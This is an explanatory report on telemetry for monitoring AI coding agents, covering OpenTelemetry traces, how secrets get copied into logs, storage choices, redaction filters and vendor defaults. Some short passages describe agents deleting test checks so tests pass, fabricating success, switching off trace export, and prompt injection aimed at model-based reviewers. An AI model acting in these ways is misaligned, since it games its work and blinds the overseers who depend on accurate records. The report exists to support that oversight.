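# Local and cloud-hosted telemetry for monitoring AI agents, and what is exposed when traces leave the machine

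## What an agent trace contains and where it can be kept

Agent telemetry is the records that software produces about an AI agent as it works, including what the agent read and wrote, which programs it ran and how long each step took. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can request an action, receive the result and choose the next action. Developers read the records to find out why a task failed or what it cost, and security staff read them to check whether the agent accessed anything it should not have. The records often contain the full text of files and commands, so whoever stores them also has a copy of what the agent read, including any passwords.

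The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose format many monitoring tools share, lists metrics, logs and traces as the forms of telemetry. Metrics are numbers added up over time, such as the tokens an agent uses per day (tokens are the units of text a model processes, often words or parts of words). Logs are single timestamped messages. A trace links the steps of one request from start to finish. Traces are usually the most informative for agents, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

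### The loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program on the developer's machine assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a note on the current folder and the developer's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which replies with a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model asks for a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model writes a message without a tool call, which may come after hundreds of tool calls.

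An agent normally uses two machines. The tools run on the endpoint, which may be a laptop or a virtual machine. The model runs in its provider's data centre, and its only information about the endpoint is what the program sends.

Someone who sees only the final message learns little about the work behind it. An agent can make a failing test pass by deleting the line that checks the result, and then truthfully report that the test passes. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one model inside nine agent frameworks on 23 benchmarks and recorded each run as alternating steps of reasoning, action and observation. Average correctness ranged from about 0.42 to 0.77 across the frameworks, while scores for planning, tool use and efficiency varied more. The range in correctness is itself fairly wide, and the comparison depends on the scale of each measure,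 but two agents can still give equally good answers and reach them very differently.

Instrumentation is the code that detects and records each step the agent takes. An exporter then sends that record to a destination. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, this can be the screen, a vendor's or open-source storage system, or the Collector, an intermediary program that receives, filters and forwards telemetry. The observer is the person, fixed rule or other language model that uses the telemetry to judge the agent.

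### A trace of one repair

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a web shop's software. The agent runs the test, reads a few source files and, in its fifth model call, requests a configuration file to see which database the test uses. Reading the file is a reasonable step, but it also contains the database password. After 15 more model calls, the agent has found the fault, changed some lines, rerun the test and written a closing message. The task took 20 model calls and, if every call except the last requested one tool, 19 tool calls.

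Each of these steps becomes a span, the record of one timed operation. In OpenTelemetry, a span has a name, start and end times, attributes (named values, such as the name of the model used) and its parent span's identifier. The span for the whole task has no parent, which marks it as the root. All spans of the task share one trace identifier, so software can rebuild the tree of spans even if they come from different machines.

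The values in a span fall into two groups. Content is the text itself: prompts, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results. Metadata is everything else. For the repair, part of the trace would look like this:

| Span | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task (root) | Start, end, session identifier, length of the request | The developer's request |
| Model call 1 | Model name, duration, tokens in and out | Instructions, tool list and request; the model's call for a test run |
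| Tool call: run the test | Tool name, duration, exit status, size of the output | The command; the error that the test printed |
| Model call 5 | Model name, duration, tokens in and out | The history so far; the model's call for the configuration file |
| Tool call: read the configuration file | Tool name, duration, size of the result | The file's path; the file's text, with the password |
| Model call 6 | Model name, duration, tokens in and out | The history again, now with the password in it; the model's next tool call |
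| Tool call: edit the code | Tool name, duration, the developer's approval | The old lines and the new lines |
| Model call 20 | Model name, duration, tokens in and out | The history, still with the password; the closing message |

The full trace has 40 spans: one root, 20 model calls and 19 tool calls. Real products use a similar layout. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, opens a root span for each user prompt and records model requests and tool calls beneath it. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes two more spans under every tool call, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution, which would bring the repair's trace to 78 spans.

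Metadata alone shows that the agent used a file-reading tool after its fifth model call, that the result was small, and how many minutes and tokens the whole job took. An observer can use this to catch a runaway loop or a surprising bill, but not to tell which file the agent opened or whether its edit repaired the shop's code or removed the check. Answering those questions requires the content, which also includes the password. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* accordingly treats content as opt-in, and advises against turning it on unless the receiving system is approved to hold the data the agent handles.

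The groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. Metadata can identify people. For example, Anthropic attaches a signed-in developer's email address to the telemetry. Even a technical error message may quote the command that failed. Content can be incomplete even with every switch on. The chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer or action, is often missing. Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form, along with a readable summary, and Anthropic blanks out the reasoning in the requests and responses that Claude Code logs.

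### Why the password appears so many times

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to send the history each time. If the agent reads a secret after model call *k* of *n*, the secret appears once in the tool result and again in the input of up to *n* − *k* later calls. In the repair, where *n* is 20 and *k* is 5, the trace contains 16 copies of the secret, one in the tool span and 15 in the inputs of calls 6 to 20.

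The trace gains more copies if the model uses the password it has read. Suppose call 9 produces a command that logs in to the database with the password written out. The password then also appears in the output of call 9, in the arguments of the tool call that runs the command, and a second time in each of the 11 inputs from call 10 onward. These 13 copies bring the total to 29.

The same repetition inflates the whole log. If the first prompt is 2,000 tokens long and each later step adds 2,000 more to the history, the inputs of the 20 calls total 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens, although only 40,000 of them are distinct. For *n* such steps, the inputs are (*n* + 1)/2 times as long as the distinct material in them, which is 10.5 times for 20 steps and 50.5 times for 100.

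One of the two assumptions behind these figures is that the agent sends its full history with each call. Codex does, and Bolin concedes that the amount of data it sends therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI's interface lets a program refer to an earlier response instead of resending the old text. Codex did not use this option when Bolin wrote, mainly because it requires OpenAI to store the conversation, which conflicts with the terms of customers who have opted out of storage. Prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, does not reduce what the program sends.

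Once a conversation's history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The shorter version may or may not contain the password, and because part of it is encrypted, someone reading the log cannot always tell.

The other assumption is that the instrumentation logs each input whole. This depends on the settings, and Claude Code supports several. With full request logging, Claude Code records the entire conversation history at each attempt, so even a retry after a network failure produces another copy (the inline version cuts each request off at 60 KB). Other settings record a tool's output once, on the span of the tool call, or add only the new material to each model call. Under those settings, the repair would leave a few copies of the password instead of 16. The higher count applies when someone logs raw requests, as a gateway (a proxy between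 agents and model providers that can record all traffic) does. For tracing in general, it is at the high end of the range.

Sixteen copies of the password in one database, behind one login, expose it to the same people as a single copy would. The extra copies make cleaning up harder, because a filter that recognises the password in the file may miss it inside a command or an error message. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) examines a more troubling case, in which one secret spreads from the model's context into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error reports, each of which may have its own readers and deletion rules. Once a secret has spread this way, changing it is more reliable than hunting for the copies.

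They prefer to keep secrets out of the context altogether. The agent names the service it needs to reach, and a separate component, called a vault, adds the credential to the outgoing request. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault they tested, and the test was small, with 16 checks that all had the expected security outcome. They still list redacting telemetry as a separate requirement, and in their rough scoring the threat of leaks through telemetry or error messages falls only from 16 to 8 out of 25. A vault would not have helped in the repair either, because the password was in an ordinary file that the agent had good reason to open.

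Secrets can also reach the context without anyone opening a file. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages for agents, from a public marketplace and traced 73.5% of the credential-leak vulnerabilities it found to debug logging. Agent frameworks feed printed output into the model's context, so a password that a programmer prints while testing, expecting it to scroll off the screen, enters the context and is then handled like any other tool result.

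### Four places to keep the record

The simplest way to store a trace is as files on the endpoint, the laptop or virtual machine where the agent runs. This doesn't send the trace to any new party. However, the agent often runs with the developer's own permissions and can then open, change or delete the files that record its actions. The trace is also exposed if the laptop is stolen, and it is lost if the owner discards the virtual machine after the task.

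A self-hosted server, which the agent's owner operates, can be nearby or remote, and it keeps traces separate from the machine that runs the agent. The owner can let that machine add new records but not alter old ones, and can compare runs from many machines in one place. Wang and colleagues' system works this way, streaming traces to a central server while the agent runs so that the evaluating software needs no access to the agent's machine. However, the owner then has to secure a server that holds the text of everyone's sessions.

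With a hosted service, a vendor takes over that job and stores the traces of many customers. According to Grafana Labs' *Data handling and privacy*, one such product, Agent Observability, stores system prompts, messages, tool calls and tool results, along with timing and token counts, when the customer's software sends them. Its ready-made connections to coding agents leave out the content unless the customer opts in. The default retention period is 30 days, but customers can ask for as little as 14 days or, by exception, as much as a year.

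The last place a trace can be kept is with the company that serves the model. It is the easiest to overlook because the company receives its copy without any telemetry. In the repair, calls 6 to 20 send the password to the provider 15 times before an exporter has sent any spans. What the provider keeps depends on its terms. Bolin writes that for customers with Zero Data Retention, OpenAI stores a decryption key but not their data. The provider's record is also incomplete. It includes the prompts and any tool output the program sends back. If a command deletes a folder and prints nothing, the provider has the command but no evidence of its effect.

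A developer who keeps all traces on the laptop avoids sending them to another recipient, but the model provider still receives the password. To keep the text in-house, the owner would also have to run the model in-house. Codex permits this because its users can point it at any server that offers the same interface.

Exporting the content to a hosted service adds a recipient and a second retention period, and deleting the content at one company leaves the other's copy in place. If each company has a small, independent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks the password is close to the sum of the two. Using a model as the observer can add another recipient. When a Grafana Labs customer has a language model score the agent's work, the service sends the text being scored to that model's provider. Grafana Labs says that the judge providers it operates retain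 nothing, but they still receive the text.

Sending traces off the endpoint can still be the right choice. An owner who already trusts one outside company with every prompt may reasonably trust a second with the traces if only the second can show what the agent did.

### What can go wrong with a record

Outsiders may gain access to a stored trace, as with any store of sensitive text. The risk grows with the number of stores and the amount of content in them. In the web shop example, a stranger could find the database password in a trace without attacking the database or the developer's laptop.

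Someone, or the agent itself, can also alter or suppress the record. Steinder and Franke (2026) note in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that ordinary programs report their status faithfully, whereas sufficiently capable agents under pressure may fabricate success or hide evidence of failure. They conclude that an auditable trace has to come from the platform beneath the agent, because the agent's own code cannot guarantee one. Traces can also be lost by accident. Claude Code exports spans every five seconds by default, and Anthropic warns that if the process is killed before it shuts down, any spans still waiting are lost. According to Anthropic, a project folder's configuration can also switch an export off unless the administrator or the developer has fixed that setting elsewhere. An agent with permission to edit the folder could in principle make that change before the next session.

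Moving the record off the endpoint quickly makes it harder to tamper with, but it also means more people could read it. Much of the disagreement over local and central collection is about whether an owner has more reason to worry about tampering or exposure.

A trace can also influence whoever reads it, and changing where it is stored does not by itself remove this risk. A trace that records content includes text from strangers, such as web pages, code comments and messages from other agents. Steinder and Franke point out that a message in natural language can reprogram the agent that receives it, and a model serving as observer is in much the same position. If the shop's configuration file included a comment telling automated reviewers to rate the session as harmless, the observer would read the comment as part of the evidence and might obey it. An agent that can read old traces might also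 pick up the database password from last week's repair, or learn from the observer's past verdicts which conduct draws attention.

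## OpenTelemetry: a common format that lets observers be exchanged

Owners may want to move their agents' traces if a hosted service raises its prices or suffers a breach. A security team may also want its own program to read the traces shown in the developers' dashboard. If the code that records the agents writes one vendor's proprietary format, each of these changes means rewriting that code in every agent.

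OpenTelemetry began in 2019 as a merger of two overlapping projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. It is hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit that supports open-source infrastructure software. According to CNCF (2026), the shared standard lets an organisation switch backends, the systems that store telemetry and let people search it, without re-instrumenting its code. This is mostly true for delivering traces, but it is much less certain that the new backend can interpret an agent's traces, because the vocabulary for agents is unfinished and many toolkits follow it only in part.

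### The layers between an agent and its observer

OpenTelemetry (2026) divides telemetry into parts that different people can write. Instrumentation creates the spans, and semantic conventions standardize the names in them, so a token count has the same name whichever toolkit produced it. The OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP) specifies how programs send spans to each other.

The data usually goes to the Collector next. Its receivers accept the data, its processors rename, redact or drop parts of it in a set order, and its exporters send the result to one or more backends, according to *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) by Honeycomb, which sells one such backend.

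OTLP ensures that a backend can unpack a span, but the backend must also recognize the names in the span to interpret it. If a token count arrives under a name the backend doesn't recognize, the backend stores it without an error and leaves it out of the totals.

If the web shop's agent sends its spans to a Collector on the same laptop, the developer can switch hosted services by editing the address and credential in the Collector's configuration. The agent, its instrumentation and the attribute names stay the same. WunderGraph's *OpenTelemetry Collector for Cosmo Router* recommends this arrangement for the company's own product, partly because the credentials for every backend are then stored in the Collector instead of in each application. It also warns that some backends expect slightly different forms of OTLP or particular headers, so the developer may need to change other settings too.

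A developer can also export traces without a Collector. A guide from Sentry, an error-tracking company, explains how to add Sentry as a second exporter in a web application's start-up code while keeping the existing one. Setup takes under 20 minutes, but the application then holds the credentials, and both destinations receive the same spans unless the developer writes a filter into the application.

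Saved searches, dashboards, alerts and access rights do not move with the data to a new backend. The old backend also keeps its copy of past traces until someone deletes them or the retention period ends. Switching can lose data too, because any change to the Collector's configuration currently restarts all its components, including those that hold unfinished traces in memory. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project has accepted a proposal to restart only the affected parts.

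The ease of adding a destination is also a security problem. Anyone who can edit the Collector's configuration can send a full copy of every session to a server of their choice without changing how the agent behaves. The configuration file therefore needs at least as much protection as the traces.

### How the conventions describe an agent

The names for AI systems begin with `gen_ai`, for generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `invoke_agent`, which covers one run of an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the spans for model calls and tool use. According to copies of the two documents from April 2026, the repair's 40 spans would have the following fields.

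| Span | Number in the repair | Required | Required when known, or recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | 1 | Operation, provider | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model; token counts | System instructions, input messages, output messages |
| Model call, such as `chat` | 20 | Operation, provider | Model requested and model that answered; token counts; reason for stopping; server address | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
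| `execute_tool` | 19 | Operation | Tool name, type and description; call identifier | Arguments, result |

The conventions require few fields. Under the April rules, a tool span could omit the tool's name. Version 1.41, released soon afterwards, made the tool's name a required part of the span's name.

The provider field may name the wrong company. Many companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, and instrumentation that detects only the interface may record `openai` when another company's model gave the answer. OpenTelemetry warns of this and suggests also checking the model names and server address, which can help an owner find out which company received the database password.

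Each `invoke_agent` span also has a kind, which is `INTERNAL` for an agent that runs inside the recorded program and `CLIENT` for a call to an agent elsewhere. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that version 1.41 made this split explicit. A `CLIENT` span gives the caller's view of a remote agent. An observer can see the remote agent's own model calls and tool calls only if that agent's operator records them and links them to the same trace.

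The opt-in fields hold the text. `gen_ai.system_instructions` holds standing instructions that the program sends separately from the chat, `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the chat history in the order the model received it, and `gen_ai.output.messages` holds the replies. With content capture on, 15 of the repair's 16 copies of the password are in `gen_ai.input.messages` and the other is in `gen_ai.tool.call.result`.

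### Omitting the text, recording it or storing it elsewhere

OpenTelemetry says instrumentation should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user asks for them. An older edition, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed instrumentation to record prompts as long as users could turn the recording off. A package that still follows the older rule may record text as soon as someone installs it, so its recording setting is worth checking.

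Users can opt in to storing the text on the spans themselves. The OpenTelemetry project considers this suitable for uses such as pre-release testing, where volumes are manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the store complies with them. This is the most convenient arrangement for an observer because everything is in one place. But long histories can exceed backends' limits on the size of a value. The last model call in the repair had an input of 40,000 tokens, very roughly 160 KB of English text.

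For production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text of messages separately and recording a reference to it on the span. A function inside the agent's program receives the messages, uploads them to a store such as the company's file storage, and writes the reference. The Collector can upload the text instead, if the text reaches it on the spans. The shop could then let every developer see the timing of a session but allow only two people to open the text.

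The upload function should run whether or not a trace is sampled (chosen for keeping). An owner who keeps one trace in 100 to save money would still be storing the text of all 100, unless the function makes its own selection. The function is also independent of the switches that put text on spans, so turning those off does not stop the uploads.

OpenTelemetry also does not yet define a common way to record the references, though its document lists this as work still to do. A replacement observer can read the spans, but its developer may have to find out where the previous system put the references and what permission is needed to follow them.

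### Full traces locally, metadata remotely

A Collector can send different versions of the same trace to two stores. The configuration below keeps the full trace on the developer's machine in Jaeger, an open-source trace store, and sends only metadata to a remote service. A SitePoint tutorial covers the local half, running a Collector and Jaeger on one computer.

```yaml
receivers:
  otlp:
    protocols:
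      grpc:
        endpoint: 127.0.0.1:4317

processors:
  transform/metadata_only:
    error_mode: propagate
    trace_statements:
      - context: resource
        statements:
          - keep_keys(resource.attributes, ["service.name"])
      - context: span
        statements:
          - keep_keys(span.attributes, ["gen_ai.operation.name",
              "gen_ai.provider.name", "gen_ai.request.model",
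              "gen_ai.conversation.id", "gen_ai.tool.name",
              "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens", "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens",
              "error.type"])
          - set(span.status.message, "")
      - context: spanevent
        statements:
          - keep_keys(spanevent.attributes, ["exception.type"])

exporters:
  otlp_grpc/local:
    endpoint: 127.0.0.1:14317
    tls:
      insecure: true
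  otlp_http/remote:
    endpoint: ${env:REMOTE_ENDPOINT}
    headers:
      authorization: ${env:REMOTE_TOKEN}

service:
  pipelines:
    traces/local:
      receivers: [otlp]
      exporters: [otlp_grpc/local]
    traces/remote:
      receivers: [otlp]
      processors: [transform/metadata_only]
      exporters: [otlp_http/remote]
```

The receiver accepts spans only from the same machine and sends them to two pipelines. The local pipeline passes them to Jaeger unchanged. The remote pipeline first deletes every attribute not on a short list. It also empties the error message on each span and strips the details of exceptions, because either may contain a command. The `resource` lines remove facts about the program as a whole, which can include the command line that started the agent and the developer's request within it.

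Both stores receive 40 spans for the repair when content capture is switched on in the agent. The local store has 16 copies of the password. The remote store has none, but it still receives the tool names, timings and token counts. Switching to a competing remote service means changing the two values that begin with `REMOTE`.

The filter lists the fields to keep because a list of fields to delete would have to include every name that text might be sent under. Deleting `gen_ai.input.messages` removes the official field, but a toolkit with its own naming could send the same history under a different name. If a name on the keep list changes, the remote service stops receiving a number, which is annoying but doesn't harm privacy.

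The line `error_mode: propagate` makes the Collector drop the affected data if a statement fails. According to Datadog, the default for this kind of processor changed in May 2026 to `ignore`, which makes the Collector continue with the next statement. That default is sensible for most telemetry, where losing spans is worse than a failed statement, but in a privacy filter it could let unfiltered text through.

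The configuration does not filter span names, where custom instrumentation might put a command or a web address. It also covers only traces. Some instrumentation sends prompts as log events, so an owner who adds a pipeline for logs would need a second filter for it. If content capture is switched on for the local store, only the filter keeps the text from reaching the remote service. An owner who doesn't need the text locally is safer leaving capture off.

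Outages at the remote service should not affect the local record. Dash0, another monitoring vendor, explains that each exporter has its own queue and retries, so one can fill up while the others continue to send. If the agent deletes its local traces, the remote service still has evidence that 40 steps took place, but not of what they contained. The owner could also have the Collector send a cryptographic hash of each tool result, which would reveal a later change to the local text. Sharing a hash carries some risk. If a file contains a weak password, someone who knows the rest of the file can use the hash to test guesses at it.

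Older examples call the exporters `otlp` and `otlphttp`. According to Datadog, these became `otlp_grpc` and `otlp_http` in version 0.144.0, though the old names still work. Most guides also include a `batch` processor to group spans before sending, which the repair's 40 spans hardly need. OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating the Collector Batch Processor* (2026) announced its retirement on 11 November. According to *告別 Batch Processor* (雷N, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to the change, grouping is now a setting of each exporter's queue (`sending_queue.batch`), and the maintainers plan to remove the old processor in May 2027.

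In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) declared version 1 of the transformation language, in which the filter is written, stable for traces, metrics and logs. It promised that existing statements will keep working throughout version 1. The promise covers the `keep_keys` function but not the attribute names passed to it.

### What pattern matching removes and what it misses

An owner may want to send the text to the remote service too, but without the secrets. The usual method is to search the text for patterns and replace whatever matches. Honeycomb favours doing this in the Collector, where one set of rules covers every application, an advantage over relying on each team to write its own.

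Patterns work well on secrets with a fixed format. GitHub's access tokens, for instance, begin with known letters, so a rule that matches those letters will rarely miss a token or delete anything else. Passwords have no fixed format, so a rule has to rely on the text around them. In the repair, suppose the configuration file contains `DB_PASSWORD=` followed by the password. A rule that deletes whatever follows that label removes all 16 copies that came from the file.

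In the version of the repair where the model also logs in to the database, the trace has 13 more copies of the password inside a login command. The rule misses all of them because they don't have the label. It removes 55% of the copies in total, so the remote service still has the password.

Searching for the password itself would catch all 29, but the Collector would need a list of the shop's secrets, which would give attackers another place to steal them from. The search would also miss the password if it were encoded, as in a database address where `%40` replaces an `@` sign.

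The format of the trace can also stop a rule from working. OpenTelemetry lets instrumentation store the messages as a single string of JSON, a text format for structured data. JSON writes a line break as a backslash and the letter n, so a rule that looks for `DB_PASSWORD` at the start of a line works on the file but not on the span. If instrumentation stores the messages as structured data instead, a rule that reads only plain text values may skip them. An update that switches between the two forms could disable a working filter without raising an error.

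Pattern-matching rules miss sensitive text that has no pattern, such as a customer's complaint, a description of an unannounced product or a page of proprietary source code. Broad rules can also delete useful information. A rule that deletes every string of 40 hexadecimal digits removes some keys, but it also removes Git commit identifiers, which a reviewer may need to see what the agent edited.

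For these reasons, a detection rate measured on one company's traces is a poor guide to the rate on another's. The rate depends on the mix of secrets, how often agents reuse them in commands, and how the instrumentation stores text. Owners can measure the rate for their own system by planting invented passwords in files, giving the agent tasks that use them, and searching the remote store for the passwords. A secret should count as missed if any copy survives, because removing 28 of its 29 copies still leaves it exposed.

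The project has also accepted a new format for describing its conventions, in which each attribute can be labeled with its sensitivity. A processor could then delete every field labeled as sensitive, whatever its name, which Datadog lists among the planned uses. This would make the keep list above easier to maintain, but because it deletes only whole fields, it would not remove a password inside a field the owner wants to send.

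### An unfinished vocabulary

CNCF announced OpenTelemetry's graduation, the foundation's highest level of maturity, on 21 May 2026. To graduate, the project had to pass an independent security audit and reviews of its governance and of core components such as the Collector. More than 12,000 people from over 2,800 companies have contributed to it. This is good evidence that the Collector will still have maintainers in a few years, which matters to an owner deciding whether to route traces through it.

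The agent vocabulary is still under development. The April 2026 copies of both documents carry the status "Development", as does each span type in them. In June, Datadog reported that version 1.42.0 of the general conventions had moved all the generative AI material to its own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* has replaced the old pages. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry, writes that the material was moved so that it could change and be versioned independently. On 21 August, the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release.

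The latest dated account is Fngi (2026), *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, dated 8 October and part of a Chinese-language series on monitoring agents. It says the conventions are still not formally stable, and that those for describing single model calls are fairly mature but those for describing several agents working together are not. In the same week, the Open Source Summit Europe (2026) programme included a talk whose abstract describes the field as fragmented, with rival conventions solving the same problems under incompatible names.

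The rival projects are converging, though. Arize, the company behind the OpenInference toolkit, has proposed donating its instrumentation code to OpenTelemetry. The proposal leaves out OpenInference's naming conventions, so that OpenTelemetry's would remain the official ones.

Writing instrumentation for every agent framework, and updating it as the framework changes, takes a lot of engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (12 November 2026) describes a test in which agents do much of that work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool then checks the telemetry the code emits against the conventions. Engineers review both the plan and the finished change.

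This could close many of the gaps in coverage. The check works best on the faults that are easiest to define, such as a misspelt name or a number sent as text. If a tool call produces no span, Weaver has nothing to compare, so the engineers have to catch the omission in their review or with a test that checks the number of spans against the known number of calls.

### How far observers are interchangeable

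The first difficulty is that instrumentation and backends may use different versions. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry told maintainers of instrumentation that used version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old names by default and offer the new ones behind a setting. Two copies of the same package can therefore describe the same model call differently, for example by recording the provider as `gen_ai.system` under the old names or `gen_ai.provider.name` under the new ones. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* reported in May 2026 that Honeycomb had built its agent features on version 1.40.0. That same month, Datadog's newsletter described a breaking change to tool spans in version 1.41.

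Toolkits also introduce differences. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) ranked 13 toolkits by how closely their output follows the conventions. Langfuse and OpenInference ranked lowest. They replaced standard names with their own, so only a backend that supports those names can use the output. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, including token counts. OpenLIT was close to the standard, but it recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of as separate spans, so an observer that counts `execute_tool` spans would find none of the repair's 19 tool calls.

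Groves calls the ranking personal, and he is a Datadog engineer who worked closely with Strands, one of the toolkits in his top group. Some of the faults may be fixed by now. But they are specific enough for anyone to check against the raw spans, which is his main advice. In the abstract of the same talk, Groves describes teams that wrongly believed they were sending data in the version 1.37 format.

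These mismatches are dangerous for monitoring because they produce no error. Suppose the shop has an alert for any job that uses more than 300,000 input tokens. The repair, at 420,000, should set it off. If a new toolkit sends the counts under another name, the backend's total is zero and the alert never fires. Fngi suggests treating attribute names as a contract with a version number, converting them to one form before export and regularly checking that the dashboard covers the data it should. A second alert for jobs that have model calls but no recorded tokens would catch this fault.

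The Collector can do some of the converting. A processor introduced in May 2026, `gen_ai_normalizer`, translates the names used by OpenInference and another toolkit, OpenLLMetry, into the official ones. It cannot restore a tool call that the toolkit never recorded.

Other information is missing before the data reaches any toolkit. Version 1.41 added a field for the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning, which shows an observer how much reasoning there was and what it cost. But if the provider encrypts or withholds the text of that reasoning, a common format cannot make it readable. An owner whose observer looks for signs of bad intent in the chain of thought therefore cannot assume that it will work with another provider's model, however well both follow the conventions.

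The same is true of any content the owner chooses to omit. Under the configuration above, one remote dashboard of costs and timings can replace another, but a remote model that judges whether the agent's edits were honest cannot replace either, because the edits never leave the laptop.

OTLP is also of little use to an observer that has to stop an action. An exporter sends a span only after the step has ended, and Claude Code's exporter may hold it for up to five more seconds. If the agent runs a command that deletes a folder in a fifth of a second, the folder is gone before the observer receives the span. The reply to an OTLP message confirms that the data arrived, but has no field for telling the agent to wait. An observer that reads the trace can still limit further damage by ending the session or cancelling a credential. To prevent the deletion, it has to be able to block the action before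 it happens, through a hook that the agent program runs before each tool call, for example, or a gateway that can refuse a request. Each agent program defines its own hooks, so replacing an observer that blocks actions may still mean writing new code for every agent.

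## What coding agents and agent toolkits send by default

Most coding agents export no traces until someone sets up a destination. Toolkits for building agents vary more. The OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit) sends traces, including their text, to OpenAI from the first run. Grafana Labs' integrations for coding agents send only metadata unless the user chooses to send more. Users can easily misjudge what leaves the machine because a session can send data out in three separate ways, and turning one off doesn't affect the others.

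### Three flows from one session

The agent sends the conversation so far to the model's provider in its model requests. It cannot work without these requests, so no telemetry setting turns them off.

Coding agents often send product analytics to their makers by default, including data on crashes and which features people use. According to Anthropic's data-usage documentation, Claude Code's analytics contain no code or file paths, and users can opt out by setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`. OpenAI's Codex documentation describes anonymous usage and health data, which users can turn off with a setting under `[analytics]`.

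Customer monitoring goes wherever the agent's owner decides, such as a Collector or a hosted service. OpenTelemetry's conventions are meant for this flow.

In Claude Code, `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` starts the customer's monitoring, while the similarly named `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` stops Anthropic's analytics. Setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` does not protect a database password, because model requests still carry it to Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's debug log marks failures of the customer's exporters `[3P telemetry]` and messages about the company's own data `[Anthropic telemetry]`. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* also distinguishes the customer's monitoring from the company's analytics for Docker's agent, which exports traces only when the user starts it with `--otel`.

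### Defaults compared

The table covers customer monitoring only. The entries for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, follow its documentation from 2025.

| Product | At the first run | Text, once an export is running | Destination | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No export | Left out; separate switches add prompts, tool details and tool output | The owner's choice | The user, or an administrator through managed settings |
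| Codex | No export | Leaves out prompts; includes part of each tool's output | The owner's choice | The user, or an administrator through a managed configuration |
| Gemini CLI | No export | Includes prompts | A receiver on the same machine, or Google Cloud | The user, or an administrator through system settings |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No export | Left out; one switch adds it | The owner's choice, or a local file | Whoever sets the variables it starts with |
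| OpenAI Agents SDK | Exports traces | Includes the inputs and outputs of models and tools | OpenAI | The application's developer |
| Google's agents-cli | Exports traces | Prompt log off in local runs, metadata only when deployed | Google Cloud | Whoever configures the project |
| Grafana's coding-agent integrations | Export metadata once installed | Left out; two wider modes | Grafana Cloud | The user, in a configuration file |

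"Text left out" means different things in different rows. Codex's `log_user_prompt` setting is off by default, so Codex logs only the length of the developer's request. But the setting doesn't cover tool output, and the event for a finished tool call includes an excerpt of that output. The configuration file in the web shop repair is short, so the excerpt would probably contain the password.

Someone who turns on Gemini CLI's telemetry export to track costs also exports prompts, unless they set `logPrompts` to false. But the export goes to a receiver on the same machine by default, so the prompts stay there until someone changes the destination.

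Claude Code has the most switches, and some of them interact. Turning on prompt logging also logs the model's replies, unless the user sets `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` to 0. The switch for tool output covers only successful calls to certain tools. The repair begins with a failing test. If Claude Code treats that test run as a failed call, the trace lacks the test's output even with the switch on. The error text is then in a separate log event, which requires the tool-details switch.

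Anthropic has also restricted who can use these switches. A project folder's settings can stop an export but cannot start one, choose its destination or add text to it. Without this restriction, a malicious repository could send the sessions of everyone who opened it to a stranger's server. An administrator can set the destination for a whole company, and Claude Code then ignores any other address a developer has set.

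Before version 2.1.217, developers could get around this lock and redirect one kind of telemetry with a more specific setting, and a beta tracing mode allowed something similar until version 2.1.251. If the administrator locks only the address, developers can still turn an export off or print it to their own screen, so the administrator has to lock the exporter setting too. Settings files on laptops do not affect sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, which need their own configuration.

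Other Anthropic products have different defaults. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the security team at Elastic, a search company, collects events from Claude Code and from Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Cowork's events include full details automatically once an administrator turns on the export. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, that control is in the company's admin settings. For its agents in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, Anthropic sends the customer's collector the prompts, tool inputs and outputs, document addresses and filenames. The default is defensible because these exports are for audits, where a record without text is of limited use. However, the administrator makes the choice for other people, whose documents end up in the log.

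### The OpenAI Agents SDK and Grafana's integrations

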